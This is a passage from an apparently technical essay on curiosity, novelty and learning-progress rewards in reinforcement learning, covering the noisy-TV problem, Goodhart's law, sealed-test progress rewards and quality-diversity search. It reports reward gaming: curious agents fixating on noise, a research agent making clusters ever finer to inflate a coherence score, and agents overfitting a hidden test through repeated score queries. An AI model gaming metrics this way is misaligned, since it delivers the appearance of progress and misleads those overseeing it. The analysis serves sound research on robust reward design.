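Selecting on a single noisy trial produces a regressional effect because the winners are partly lucky. Manheim and Garrabrant's model gives every candidate the same amount of noise, but here some candidates are noisier than others and selection favours them, so the noise can grow from one generation to the next. Eventually, reaching a new place may be unrelated to skill, and the effect becomes extremal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution only in a footnote, as another form of selection pressure, and their models don't cover noise that selection increases.

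### How a proxy can help at first and then harm

A flawed proxy can still be useful for a while. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small artificial worlds, such as grids and random networks of states. They drew two random reward functions for each world, treated one as the true goal, and mixed the two in different proportions to obtain better and worse proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength and found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points in all.

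Their explanation is geometric. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Optimisation moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest and slides along any face it hits.

In an invented example, two numbers $x$ and $y$ describe a policy. The true score is $x$, the proxy is $0.6x + 0.8y$, and the policy must satisfy $x + y/2 \le 5$ and $y \le 8$. Starting from (0, 0), optimising the proxy moves the policy in a straight line to (3, 4), where it meets the first limit. The true score there is 3 and the proxy is 5. Moving along that limit to (1, 8) raises the proxy to 7 but lowers the true score to 1.

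A curious agent could follow a similar course. While the rooms of a building are unfamiliar, a confidently wrong prediction can have a squared error of up to 1 per pixel, so the rooms can give more reward than the coin pixel. Once those errors drop below 0.25, the coin pixel gives more. Suppose there is also a task reward of 1 at the end of a familiar route of 100 steps. Watching the coin pixel for 100 steps gives $25\beta$, where $\beta$ is the weight on the intrinsic reward, so the agent gets more reward from the noise than from the task if $\beta$ is above 0.04. Karwowski and colleagues' experiments do not establish that this happens, because their rewards stayed fixed during training, while a curiosity reward changes as the agent learns.

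They also found a rule for stopping early that prevented the drop in every experiment, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which measures how far apart they are. If the true goal is to find stepping stones, researchers would probably struggle to set that limit, because they cannot recognise stepping stones in advance.

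*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that if the proxy differs from the goal by at most $\varepsilon$ for every policy, then the policy that is best by the proxy falls at most $2\varepsilon$ short of the best possible one, because the proxy can undervalue the best policy by at most $\varepsilon$ and overvalue the chosen one by at most $\varepsilon$. The condition has to hold for all policies, including those that only strong optimisation would reach, and an error that looks small on tested cases may be much larger there. With a coin pixel, the reward that reflects no learning grows the longer the agent stays, reaching 250 after 1,000 steps.

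### Novelty without capability

A novelty reward can fail as a proxy even without noise. In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) ask how to measure the progress of a system that keeps learning new tasks without end. They argue that novelty, which earlier measures track, is generally unrelated to capability. For example, a process that evolves an agent across an endless range of mazes and steadily enlarges the agent's memory may score highly on novelty, but the agent still only solves mazes.

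A measure that requires the agent to succeed can still be gamed. Some metrics, for example, count the tasks on which an agent has improved. An agent that struggles with each new variety of maze before solving it will keep raising that count without becoming more generally capable.

The maze example is harder to dismiss than the coin pixel, because the agent can learn the mazes, so the example would also count against a reward for learning. But it is a weaker illustration of Goodhart's law, because Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires a relationship that optimisation then destroys, and novelty in mazes may never have been related to other abilities. "Unrelated" is also too strong a word for what the example shows, since the process stays within mazes because something confines it there. Jiang and colleagues themselves credit novelty search with discovering useful stepping stones that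 goal-based search would overlook.

### Rewards that shrink with repetition

Defenders of novelty and curiosity rewards have a good reply to much of this. These rewards shrink when the agent repeats itself, while most proxies keep rewarding the same exploit.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a recent case of an ordinary proxy being gamed. A research agent that had to improve a system for sorting items into a hierarchy of clusters found it could raise the coherence score by making the clusters ever finer. The hierarchy became unusable, with deep levels that held single items. The developers had to limit the number of levels and add a measure of usability, and even then none of 15 runs met all three usability criteria. Nothing in the coherence score reduced the reward for repeating the trick.

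A count-based bonus shrinks with each repeat visit to a state. If the bonus is $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit, 10,000 visits to one state earn about 199 in total, while one visit to each of 10,000 states earns 10,000. The archive has the same effect in novelty search. Jiang and colleagues add that the intrinsic reward tends to zero as uncertainty falls, so the agent ends up pursuing almost nothing but the task. Any distortion would then be temporary, though they note that designers may still need to lower the weight $\beta$ over time.

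A curiosity reward that shrinks as things become familiar can also discourage bad behaviour that nobody thought to penalise. The agents in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* received no game score and no signal that a game had ended, yet they learned to avoid dying. Death returned them to the opening of the game, which they had seen often enough to predict well, so it earned them little reward.

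This protection fails if repetition does not reduce the reward. The error on the coin pixel cannot fall below 0.25, however often the agent looks at it. Exact counting also fails on a screen of static, because 84 by 84 black or white pixels can form $2^{7056}$ images. Practically every frame is a first visit and earns the full bonus.

In novelty search, the protection against gaming depends on the size of the behaviour space. Erratic controllers are a temporary problem in a maze of 100 areas, because once the archive covers 95 of them, a random stop has only a 5% chance of counting as new. With 100 irrelevant dimensions, even splitting each one into two halves gives about $10^{30}$ combinations, while Lehman and Stanley's maze runs allowed 250,000 evaluations. The archive will never cover more than a tiny fraction of that space, so the search can keep finding behaviours that count as new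 indefinitely.

Endless mazes cause trouble because there is always another maze, even though the reward for each one shrinks. Something similar may have happened in the video game Pong. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* found that games grew longer while the score levelled off, and concluded that the agent was maximising the number of ball bounces. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that they broke the game emulator. Small variations between bounces presumably kept some reward coming.

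A designer can also weaken the protection by accident, for instance by dividing the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of its spread, as Burda and colleagues do. If the rewards and the estimate both halve, the agent receives as much as before. This happens less when the estimate gives more weight to the early, larger rewards.

Burda and colleagues also mention older methods that reward improvement in the model's predictions instead of the remaining error. For the coin pixel, that reward would fall to zero once the model's guess settled at 0.5.

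## The view that rewarding learning, not surprise, removes the problem

A world model that has learned everything it can about a pixel set by coin flips keeps making prediction errors, but it no longer improves. Some researchers therefore want to reward curious agents for *learning progress*, the improvement of the agent's model over time, and expect that these agents will stop seeking out noise. The idea is nearly as old as the curiosity reward.

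### Schmidhuber's two rewards

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, published rewards for both surprise and learning in 1991. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, he rewarded a controller, the part of the agent that chooses actions, for the world model's prediction error. He expected this reward to limit itself, since it would shrink as situations became familiar.

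In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) identified what is now called the noisy-TV problem in his own proposal. A mapping that is too hard for the model to learn causes the same problem, so he also wanted the agent to work on easy things before hard ones.

His solution was a second network that learns from the model's past errors how large an error to expect in each situation. The reward is the fall in that expected error after each new observation, and it is negative if the expected error rises. For a coin pixel, the second network would learn to expect an error of about 0.25. Later frames would push its estimate slightly up or down, and the rewards and penalties would roughly cancel.

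Schmidhuber tested the idea in an artificial world of 100 states that reacted partly at random and partly in a fixed way. The model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. The agent learned which states still allowed improvement and concentrated on them. But random exploration is a weak baseline, and the paper doesn't compare the new reward with his earlier one.

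He also suggested a variant in which a network predicts how training will change the model's output, and the reward is the absolute size of the predicted change. Noise pulls the output in different directions, so the expected change is close to zero. But the absolute value discards the sign, so a predictable change for the worse would be rewarded as much as an improvement of the same size.

### How noise can still earn a reward

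The coin pixel shows why a reward for learning progress should be zero for noise, and also how this protection can fail. The expected error cannot fall below 0.25. If the model's first guess is 0, its expected error starts at 0.5, so the agent can receive at most 0.25 in total reward, however long it watches. If the first guess is 0.5, the agent can receive no reward.

However, an agent cannot observe its expected error, and a careless estimate brings the problem back. Suppose the agent's reward is the drop in the model's squared error on a frame after training on that same frame, and each update moves the model's guess a tenth of the way towards the value it has just seen. If the guess is 0.5 and the pixel turns out white (1), the guess moves to 0.55 and the error on that frame falls from 0.25 to 0.2025, so the agent receives a reward of 0.0475. If the next pixel is black (0), the guess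 moves to 0.495 and the reward is about 0.057. The agent is rewarded for both frames, although the model has learned nothing from them.

With this learning rule, the reward is always 19% of the error before the update, because $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, so it is just a scaled-down prediction-error reward. The coin pixel gives a total reward of about 5 over a hundred frames and keeps giving more, while a pixel that is always white gives 0.25 altogether. Making the updates smaller over time would let this reward fade. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) also criticise one-step improvement as a noisy estimate from a single sample, and they train a network to estimate the irreducible error instead.

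### Robots that compare like with like

Noise in the physical world is often less obvious than static. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) gives the example of a robot that seeks prediction errors and discovers that it can get them by running fast into a wall. The bounce follows ordinary mechanics, but the robot does not know its own body and the wall well enough to predict it, so it may keep crashing.

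Earlier systems tried to avoid this by rewarding a fall in the recent average error. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that this reward fails once a robot can do several things. Suppose its average error is 0.8 when it tries to grip objects and 0.1 when it looks at a still wall. Switching from gripping to looking lowers the error by 0.7, which may be far more than the robot could lower it by getting better at gripping. Switching back would raise the error by 0.7, but a robot that chooses the action with the largest immediate reward ignores this.

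Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity measures a robot's learning progress separately for each kind of situation. It stores the robot's experiences and divides them into regions, each with its own predictor and list of past errors. When a region holds too many experiences, the method splits it in two along whichever measurement best separates different outcomes. Progress is how far a region's average error, typically taken over about 25 predictions, has fallen from the same average 15 predictions earlier. The robot usually chooses the action whose region has shown the most progress and sometimes acts at random.

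The first test used a simulated robot that had two wheels and could make sounds. A toy in the room moved at random if the sound was in one range of frequencies, stopped moving if it was in a second, and jumped to the robot if it was in a third. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy. The third case was easy to learn, because the distance was always about zero. The second was harder, because the distance depended on the speeds of the wheels. The first was impossible to learn, because the toy moved at random.

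For the first 250 steps, the robot made all kinds of sounds. It then focused on the sounds that made the toy jump to it, and later on those that made the toy stop. It rarely made the sounds that sent the toy off at random. In 100 repetitions, it learned the harder case about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random, although the random robot was ahead at first. The first robot's final error was also slightly lower. A third robot that sought the largest errors spent its time in uninteresting situations.

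Oudeyer and colleagues then put a Sony robot dog on a baby's play mat with toys that it could bite, bash or look at. The robot again began with activities that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones, and avoided those it could learn nothing from.

The researchers compared the simulated robots on a separate set of situations, collected in advance by a robot that acted at random, and stopped all learning during the test. Each robot's reward came from the situations it had chosen for itself, not from this set.

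### Progress as compression

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, turned his idea into a general theory of what makes something interesting. A model that predicts data well can also store it in fewer bits, because it needs short codes for what it expects and long codes only for surprises. The law of gravity, for instance, replaces a great many separate records of falling objects with a short rule. He proposed to reward an agent for the number of bits it saves by improving its model:

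$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

Here $h$ is everything the agent has observed so far, and $C(p,h)$ is the number of bits that the model $p$ needs to store it. Both models have to be tested on the same data, because otherwise the agent could seem to improve merely by moving on to something easier.

Suppose that $h$ is the record of 10,000 tosses of a fair coin. A model that gives heads a probability of one half encodes the record in about 10,000 bits. No model can be expected to do better, so the agent gets no reward for further tosses. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, a model that learns this bias needs only about 4,700 bits. The agent is rewarded once for the saving of about 5,300 bits, and then gets no more reward for the old record. Schmidhuber describes a dark room and a screen of white noise as equally boring for the same reason, since the agent can already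 compress the dark room almost completely and will never compress the noise.

What counts as noise depends on the learner. The digits of π look random to any simple statistical method, although a short program can generate them. An agent that can't find such a program would treat the digits as noise and move on. This is sensible for an agent with limited resources, but it means that a progress reward can't distinguish what is random from what is too hard for the agent to learn.

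The theory also assumes that a better explanation of the past helps the agent later. Schmidhuber explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity is harmful. Because the agent's actions determine what enters its history $h$, it can fill $h$ with things that are easy to learn but useless. Critics object that an agent can keep learning trivial tasks forever.

### Novel and learnable

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) use the same idea to define *open-endedness*, a system's ability to keep producing interesting things. They call a system open-ended for a particular observer if its products are both novel and learnable. The observer studies the products one after another and tries to predict later ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting product $T$ after studying the first $t$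 products.

The system is novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is some $T'$ still further ahead with

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so an observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict. It is learnable if studying more always helps, that is, if for all $t < t' < T$

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

A television that shows static fails the novelty condition, because the observer gradually learns the probabilities of the pixels, after which no frame is harder to predict than any other. Until then, the static would pass a test for learnability alone. If someone keeps switching the television to random channels, each with its own arbitrary pattern, it can stay novel and would pass a test for novelty alone. But it is not learnable, because the earlier channels give no information about the next one.

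Hughes and colleagues define what an observer can learn from a system, but they do not propose a reward. They require the observer to choose the measure of error in advance, without knowing the system. Otherwise, the observer might ignore what the system produces, invent other products and declare the system open-ended. The chosen measure also determines which features matter, as a behaviour descriptor does in novelty search.

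A system can meet the definition without fully exploring its domain. The definition's main example is AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go. It kept finding strategies that surprised experts, and the experts improved by studying them. Yet researchers have since found simple strategies that amateurs can learn and that defeat versions of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero.

### Predicting progress before paying for it

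An agent normally can't tell how much it could learn from something until it has learned it, but a system that generates its own training material has to choose that material before using computing time to learn from it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, therefore define interestingness as a forecast of compression progress and ask whether past progress predicts future progress.

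They imagine searching for ever shorter programs that produce a given piece of data while allowing the programs more and more running time. Occasionally, the extra time makes a shorter program possible. They prove that the chance of another such improvement falls exponentially with the time since the last one. Expected further progress also depends on assumptions about where the data come from. It is much higher if a randomly chosen program produced the data than under their simplest assumption, which depends only on length. Experiments with three very simple kinds of computer, including a minimal programming language, agreed with the theory.

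This supports a rule that a curious agent should give up on whatever has stopped yielding progress, which would likely include static. The same rule would make the agent abandon subjects that need a long period of apparently fruitless study, as some mathematics does. The forecast would also be hard to learn. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that what is interesting changes as the agent learns, that measuring actual progress can take a full round of training, and that it is hard to tell which examples in a large batch produced an improvement.

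### Rewards from a sealed test

In their preprint *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) ask how far a progress reward can exceed what the agent has learned. The agent may train on whatever it likes, but its reward comes from a fixed test. The test is sealed, so the agent can't choose, change or inspect its contents and learns about it only through the scores the designers release.

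Let $\mathcal{E}(\theta)$ be the average loss on the test of a model with parameters $\theta$, where a lower loss means better predictions. The reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = \mathcal{E}(\theta_{t-1}) - \mathcal{E}(\theta_t)$$

If the model gets worse, the reward is negative. The sum of all rewards up to step $T$ is

$$\big(\mathcal{E}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{E}(\theta_1)\big)+\big(\mathcal{E}(\theta_1)-\mathcal{E}(\theta_2)\big)+\dots+\big(\mathcal{E}(\theta_{T-1})-\mathcal{E}(\theta_T)\big)=\mathcal{E}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{E}(\theta_T)$$

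because every loss between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the loss goes from 3.0 to 2.4, up to 2.7 and down to 2.0, the rewards are 0.6, −0.3 and 0.7. They add up to 1.0, which is exactly the improvement from 3.0 to 2.0. However the agent behaves along the way, it cannot collect more than it has improved.

The fixed test that provides this certainty also limits the total reward to the initial loss minus the lowest possible loss, so an agent that masters the test earns nothing more, however much there is left to learn elsewhere. Hughes and colleagues' definition requires novelty that never runs out, which a fixed test cannot provide. Somebody also has to decide beforehand what is worth learning, which is the kind of commitment Lehman and Stanley wanted to avoid.

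**A finite test.** In practice, the test consists of $n$ examples, and the measured loss $\widehat{\mathcal{E}}$ differs a little from the true one. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference for any model that the agent could reach. The measured rewards add up to $\widehat{\mathcal{E}}(\theta_0)-\widehat{\mathcal{E}}(\theta_T)$. The first term is at most $\mathcal{E}(\theta_0)+\Delta$ and the second is at least $\mathcal{E}(\theta_T)-\Delta$, so

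$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat r_t \le \mathcal{E}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{E}(\theta_T)+2\Delta$$

The agent can overstate its progress by at most $2\Delta$, however long it trains, because the error depends only on the first and last models. As with the $2\varepsilon$ bound for proxies in general, the condition has to hold for every model the agent can reach.

If there are $N$ possible models and the loss lies between 0 and $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

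$$\Delta \le R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 1,000 models, 512 test examples, 95% confidence and Mittal and Gupta's maximum loss of 4.6, this puts $\Delta$ at no more than about 0.47. Halving this bound takes four times as many examples. In their experiments, the measured difference shrank in proportion to $n^{-0.527}$, close to the theoretical $n^{-0.5}$.

This bound is weak for large neural networks. A network with a million 32-bit weights has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so the formula would require about 1.1 billion test examples to bring $\Delta$ down to a tenth of the maximum loss. The real difference may be much smaller, because training reaches only a small part of these settings, but the formula doesn't account for this. Mittal and Gupta accept that the bound becomes uninformative if the network can memorise the test.

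Suppose the reward is the reduction in a model's loss on a test, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The average loss equals the entropy of the answer, which no model can remove, plus a nonnegative term that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The total reward from a noisy part of the test therefore cannot exceed its initial loss minus its entropy. For example, a model that expects a fair coin to land heads nine times in ten has an average loss of about 1.74 bits, and the coin's entropy is 1 bit. Learning that the coin is fair earns about 0.74 bits of reward, after which the coin provides no more.

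Mittal and Gupta checked the central steps of these proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. They did not check the formula for $\Delta$ in Lean, but it follows from standard results.

### Where the guarantee breaks

The proof depends on the negative rewards. If the designer replaces them with zero, the agent can earn reward by repeatedly forgetting and relearning. For example, a model whose loss alternates between 2 and 3 earns 1 each time it relearns and gets no penalty when it forgets, so after a hundred rounds it has earned 100 without any net improvement. In Mittal and Gupta's experiment, which cycled a model between states, the ordinary rewards added up to −0.07, matching a slight loss of ability. With the negative rewards removed, the same sequence of models earned 1.42. The gap appeared in all 20 repetitions.

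Measuring progress on the agent's own data also breaks the guarantee, because each step uses a different set of examples and the intermediate losses no longer cancel. An agent could improve steadily on material it has chosen while getting worse on everything else. In the experiment, progress measured this way came to between 29 and 30, about 40 times the improvement of 0.72 to 0.74 that the same models made on the sealed test.

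The overstatement was about as large when the agent's data had no deliberate bias as when the bias was moderate. This suggests that much of it came from measuring each update on the examples that had just produced it, as in the coin example, and that cherry-picking mattered less. With the strongest bias, the models became slightly worse on the sealed test. These results cast doubt on the older learning-progress rewards, which also relied on the agent's own experience. However, Oudeyer and colleagues' averaging and Schmidhuber's second network should reduce the error that comes from reusing the same examples.

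A test can also become unreliable when models are trained on it. Mittal and Gupta trained models directly on a test of only 24 examples. The models appeared to improve by 2.39 but got worse by 1.50 on fresh examples. The bound still holds in this case, but $\Delta$ has become so large that the bound is useless.

An agent that never sees the test examples can still overfit to them through its scores. It tries a small change, keeps it if the score improves, and drops it otherwise. After thousands of attempts, it has adapted to that test's peculiarities. With 8,000 attempts on a test of 200 examples, such an agent overstated its progress by 3.24, exceeding the bound of 1.64, and the attack succeeded in all 20 repetitions. The attack always worked on tests of up to 800 examples and never on tests of 3,200 or more.

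Giving away less information also helped. When the designers drew a new subset of the test each time, the overstatement fell to 1.37, just within the bound. Three other methods reduced it to zero: rounding the scores, reporting a new score only if it clearly beat the previous best, and releasing a score only once. These defences have a drawback for a curious agent, because a score it receives only once can't guide its training step by step.

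Even without cheating, a higher reward doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers. The loss measures how good the model's probabilities are, so a model can earn a reward by becoming less overconfident while giving the same answers. Mittal and Gupta confirmed this by rescaling the models' confidence, which changed the loss but not the accuracy.

### The comparison of reward signals

Mittal and Gupta also compared their reward with other curiosity rewards by training models on a mix of learnable puzzles and noise. In 24 families of puzzles, the model had to discover a rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. Another eight families consisted of random grids. At each step, a scheduler chose a family for the model to train on, favouring families that had earned high rewards but still choosing partly at random. Each run lasted 5,000 steps, and the scheduler differed between runs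 only in the reward it received.

One of the other rewards was ICM, the intrinsic curiosity module, which measures prediction error on learned features. The features come from a network trained to infer which action led from one observation to the next, so they should leave out details unrelated to the agent's actions. The comparison also included RND and three schedules without any curiosity reward. One chose families at random, one took them in turn, and an "oracle" used advance knowledge of which families were noise to skip them.

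| Reward or schedule | Share of training spent on noise | Accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed-test progress | 21.9% | 0.387 | 1.748 |
| Prediction error | 50.4% | 0.338 | 1.845 |
| RND | 25.1% | 0.371 | 1.751 |
| ICM | 17.9% | 0.347 | 1.808 |
| Random choice | 25.0% | 0.376 | 1.773 |
| Families in turn | 25.0% | 0.371 | 1.778 |
| Oracle | 0.0% | 0.391 | 1.728 |

Rewarding prediction error produced the noisy-TV problem. Noise made up a quarter of the families but took half of the training, and accuracy was the lowest of all. The sealed-test reward cut noise's share of training by more than half, but this was only about three percentage points below the 25% that random choice would give it. Some of the training that still went to noise may have come from the scheduler's own random choices.

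The differences in accuracy were also small. The sealed-test reward beat prediction error and ICM in all 20 repetitions and RND in 17, but it beat random choice by only 0.011. Even the oracle beat random choice by just 0.015, so this experiment left little room for any reward to show an advantage. The gap in test loss between the sealed-test reward and RND was 0.003, far smaller than the variation between runs.

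ICM spent less of its training on noise than any other reward, so it would rank first by that measure alone, but its accuracy was lower than that of random choice. ICM still rewards error instead of improvement, so it may have concentrated on learnable families that remained hard and neglected others where the model could have learned more.

The sealed-test reward also had an advantage because the experiment judged the models on a sealed test, and only this reward gave the scheduler information about such a test. A designer would have no comparable test to offer where nobody can say in advance what the agent should know.

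Mittal and Gupta call their result "a measurement condition, not a safety guarantee". They do not claim that the test captures everything a developer cares about, or that an agent whose reward stays within the bound is safe. The main risk they see is that people will use such rewards without a properly sealed test and take the figures as proof of real improvement.

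## The view that novelty needs a second test, such as quality or human interest

A reward for learning progress should ignore noise, but it favours any skill that an agent can still improve, however pointless, such as putting a fork one centimetre further to the left. Some researchers conclude that no formula for newness or learnability is enough alone, and that a search needs a second test. In one version, the test is a condition on the behaviour, such as staying upright or performing well. In the other, people or a language model trained on human writing judge which new things are interesting. Lehman and Stanley helped develop both.

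### A minimum that every candidate must meet

Novelty search struggled when Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall of their maze, because robots could always earn more novelty by wandering further outside. In 2010 they proposed a remedy, minimal-criteria novelty search, in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*. A candidate must meet a fixed condition, such as staying inside the maze, before its novelty counts:

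$$\text{score}(x) = \begin{cases}\rho(x) & \text{if } x \text{ meets the condition}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model is biology, where every organism has to survive and reproduce, and evolution keeps finding new ways of doing both.

The rule needs some candidates that meet the condition from the start. In one task in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, five robots had to share a single charging station, and only about 1% of random controllers kept even one robot alive to the end. If the condition were keeping at least one robot alive, a starting population of 200 would contain about two possible parents, and all the others would score zero.

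*Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) resets its quality threshold in each generation, so some parents always remain. It ranks candidates by a task score and gives a novelty score only to those above a chosen percentile. However, the task score may be deceptive. If the percentile were 50 and the cul-de-sac in Lehman and Stanley's hard maze held more than half of the population, the rule would eliminate every robot in the first half of the correct corridor.

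A second test usually reduces variety. *Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (2020) evolved houses for a game environment modelled on The Sims. Novelty search alone found about 181 novel houses on average, but the population's average quality score was 0.033. When houses needed a quality score of at least 0.1, the search found about 62 novel houses, and average quality rose over the generations. Raising the required score to 0.2 made almost no difference.

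Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, found that the strictness of the condition for reproducing mattered a great deal in a simulated world called Chromaria. Its creatures are coloured images that move under the control of an evolved neural network. A creature reproduces only if it plants itself where the ground's colours are similar enough to its own. Planted bodies stay in place and change the colours available to later creatures. Chromaria has no novelty score, so the experiment isolates the effect of the condition.

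Each run lasted 350,000 reproductions. The researchers measured variety by sorting the parents' colour mixtures into 216 bins and counting how many each run filled.

| Required colour match | Runs | Bins filled (of 216) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | The world hardly changed |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | Steady, orderly change |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | The widest variety of behaviours |
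| No condition | 10 | 216 | Creatures stopped planting and the world stopped changing |

Without a condition, crashing into walls became common, and the creatures eventually lost even the ability to try to plant. Yet these runs filled as many bins as the runs with the most varied behaviour, so the number of bins filled was a poor guide to what people would want from such a world. Under every condition, the number of creatures that planted successfully roughly doubled over the run.

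### Novelty and performance as two scores

A search can score each candidate for both novelty and performance instead of excluding those that fail a condition. Many methods compare candidates by *dominance*, which avoids having to decide how much performance a given amount of novelty is worth. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The preferred parents are the candidates that no other candidate dominates.

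Suppose robot A has a novelty of 9 and walks 1 metre, B has a novelty of 5 and walks 5 metres, C has a novelty of 1 and walks 9 metres, and D has a novelty of 4 and walks 4 metres. B dominates D because it is better on both scores, but none of A, B and C dominates another, so selection prefers all three as parents. Using two scores therefore does not guarantee that each parent is both new and good, since A barely walks and C is nearly a copy of earlier robots.

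*Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* also uses performance to weight the numbers in the behaviour descriptor. It estimates the mutual information between each number and the task score, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. The number's weight is this estimate plus 0.25, so that no number is ignored entirely. A number with an estimate of 1 therefore gets five times the weight of a number with an estimate of 0, and the same gap between two robots adds 25 times as much to their squared distance. This reduces the effect of irrelevant differences, but it also lets a deceptive task score influence what counts as new.

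### The best of each kind

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, object that rewarding both novelty and overall performance neglects kinds of creature that can never perform as well as others. A cheetah will always outrun an ant, but a search for interesting ways of moving should keep both.

Lehman and Stanley evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures and measured novelty by body shape. Searching only for new body shapes would have been nearly useless, because a body with an arbitrary shape almost never moves well. They point out that earlier novelty experiments had measured novelty with descriptors at least weakly linked to performance. In the maze, for example, a robot that keeps stopping in new places will eventually stop at the goal. So the early successes of novelty search relied partly on a second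 test implicit in the descriptor.

One solution was to pair novelty with a score for *local competition*, which rewards a creature for outperforming the creatures most similar to it. If the score is the number of its ten nearest neighbours that a creature beats, an ant-like creature that travels 2 metres and beats nine scores higher than a cheetah-like one that travels 50 metres and beats four. This approach became known as *quality-diversity search*. MAP-Elites, a widely used later method, divides the space of descriptors into cells and keeps the best candidate found in each.

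In a single run, local competition produced a greater variety of working bodies than competition among all creatures did, but its fittest creatures were less fit. Lehman and Stanley expected this, because a fixed-size population that explores more kinds of body has fewer individuals to refine each kind.

### Whether a condition brings back the goal

These methods require the designer to define "viable" or "good", which is close to the kind of judgement that novelty search was supposed to make unnecessary. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* says that combining novelty with a goal works in some cases, but that in others even partly restoring the goal does harm, because the goal penalises the stepping stones that the search needs. A condition for reproducing can also remove stepping stones. If a two-legged robot had to stay upright to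 reproduce, the search would discard the robots that fall over in promising ways.

Defenders reply that a condition only rules things out and does not steer the search. Soros and colleagues add that it lets through innovations with no immediate benefit, which competition would discard. This reply is fair for a loose condition such as staying inside a maze, but weaker for Chromaria, where raising the required match from 87.5% to 95% cut the number of filled bins from 178.5 to 51. The designer had to find a suitable value by experiment.

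Local competition defends better against deception. If robots in the maze compete only with robots that stop near them, those in the cul-de-sac cannot displace those in the corridor, however much closer to the goal they are. A misleading score can then distort selection only within a neighbourhood.

The designer can also let part of the condition evolve. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017), mazes evolve alongside the agents that must navigate them, and each population has its own minimal criterion. A single run produced many different mazes and successful routes without a descriptor or an archive.

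### People as judges of promise

Woolley and Stanley, in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, left the second test to people. Their program showed the user a small set of robot paths through a maze, and the user picked the promising ones. The user could then ask for a few mutated offspring, a short novelty search starting from the chosen robots, or a goal-based search to refine them.

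Six people who knew evolutionary algorithms each produced five solutions to both of Lehman and Stanley's mazes. On the medium maze, they needed an average of 6,729 evaluations, compared with 22,116 for novelty search alone. On the hard maze, they needed 7,481, compared with 33,320. A solution took about 30 choices and five to seven minutes.

Woolley and Stanley tested whether the explanation was that people could see the whole maze by giving a goal-based search credit for passing points along the correct route. The search needed 22,594 evaluations on the medium maze and 26,954 on the hard one, so credit for following the route gave it little advantage over novelty search. They suggest that people also noticed signs of trouble that are hard to put into a formula, such as needless loops in a robot's path.

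The experiment is still weak evidence about interest for its own sake, because the users knew where the robot had to go and could use a goal-based search. People also tire quickly, so a typical session of this kind lasts 10 to 20 generations, far too few to supervise a learning agent over millions of steps.

### Endless variants of the same task

In *OMNI* (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness), Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) used a language model instead of a person to judge what is interesting. Lehman and Stanley, who invented novelty search, are both authors, so here they accept part of the case against it. Zhang and colleagues quote Strathern's version of Goodhart's law and apply it to formulas for novelty, diversity and exploration in general. They write that an agent could exploit a novelty measure by producing many solutions that look different but are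 all trivial.

Another argument against learning progress applies even when researchers measure it accurately. An agent could spend its whole life rearranging silverware into slightly new patterns. It would improve at each one, so a rule that favours improvement would never move it on to anything else.

OMNI keeps learning progress as its first test. The agent receives a task together with its observations and a reward for completing it, and a *curriculum* decides which task it practises next. The program regularly measures how often the agent succeeds at each task and keeps two running averages. One, $p_{\text{recent}}$, follows recent results, and the other, $p_{\text{gradual}}$, averages the first one again and so lags behind it. Learning progress is

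$$LP = \left| f(p_{\text{recent}}) - f(p_{\text{gradual}}) \right|$$

where $f$ magnifies differences between low success rates, so that the agent's first successes at a hard task stand out. If the success rate is steady, whether the agent always fails or always succeeds, the averages agree and progress is zero.

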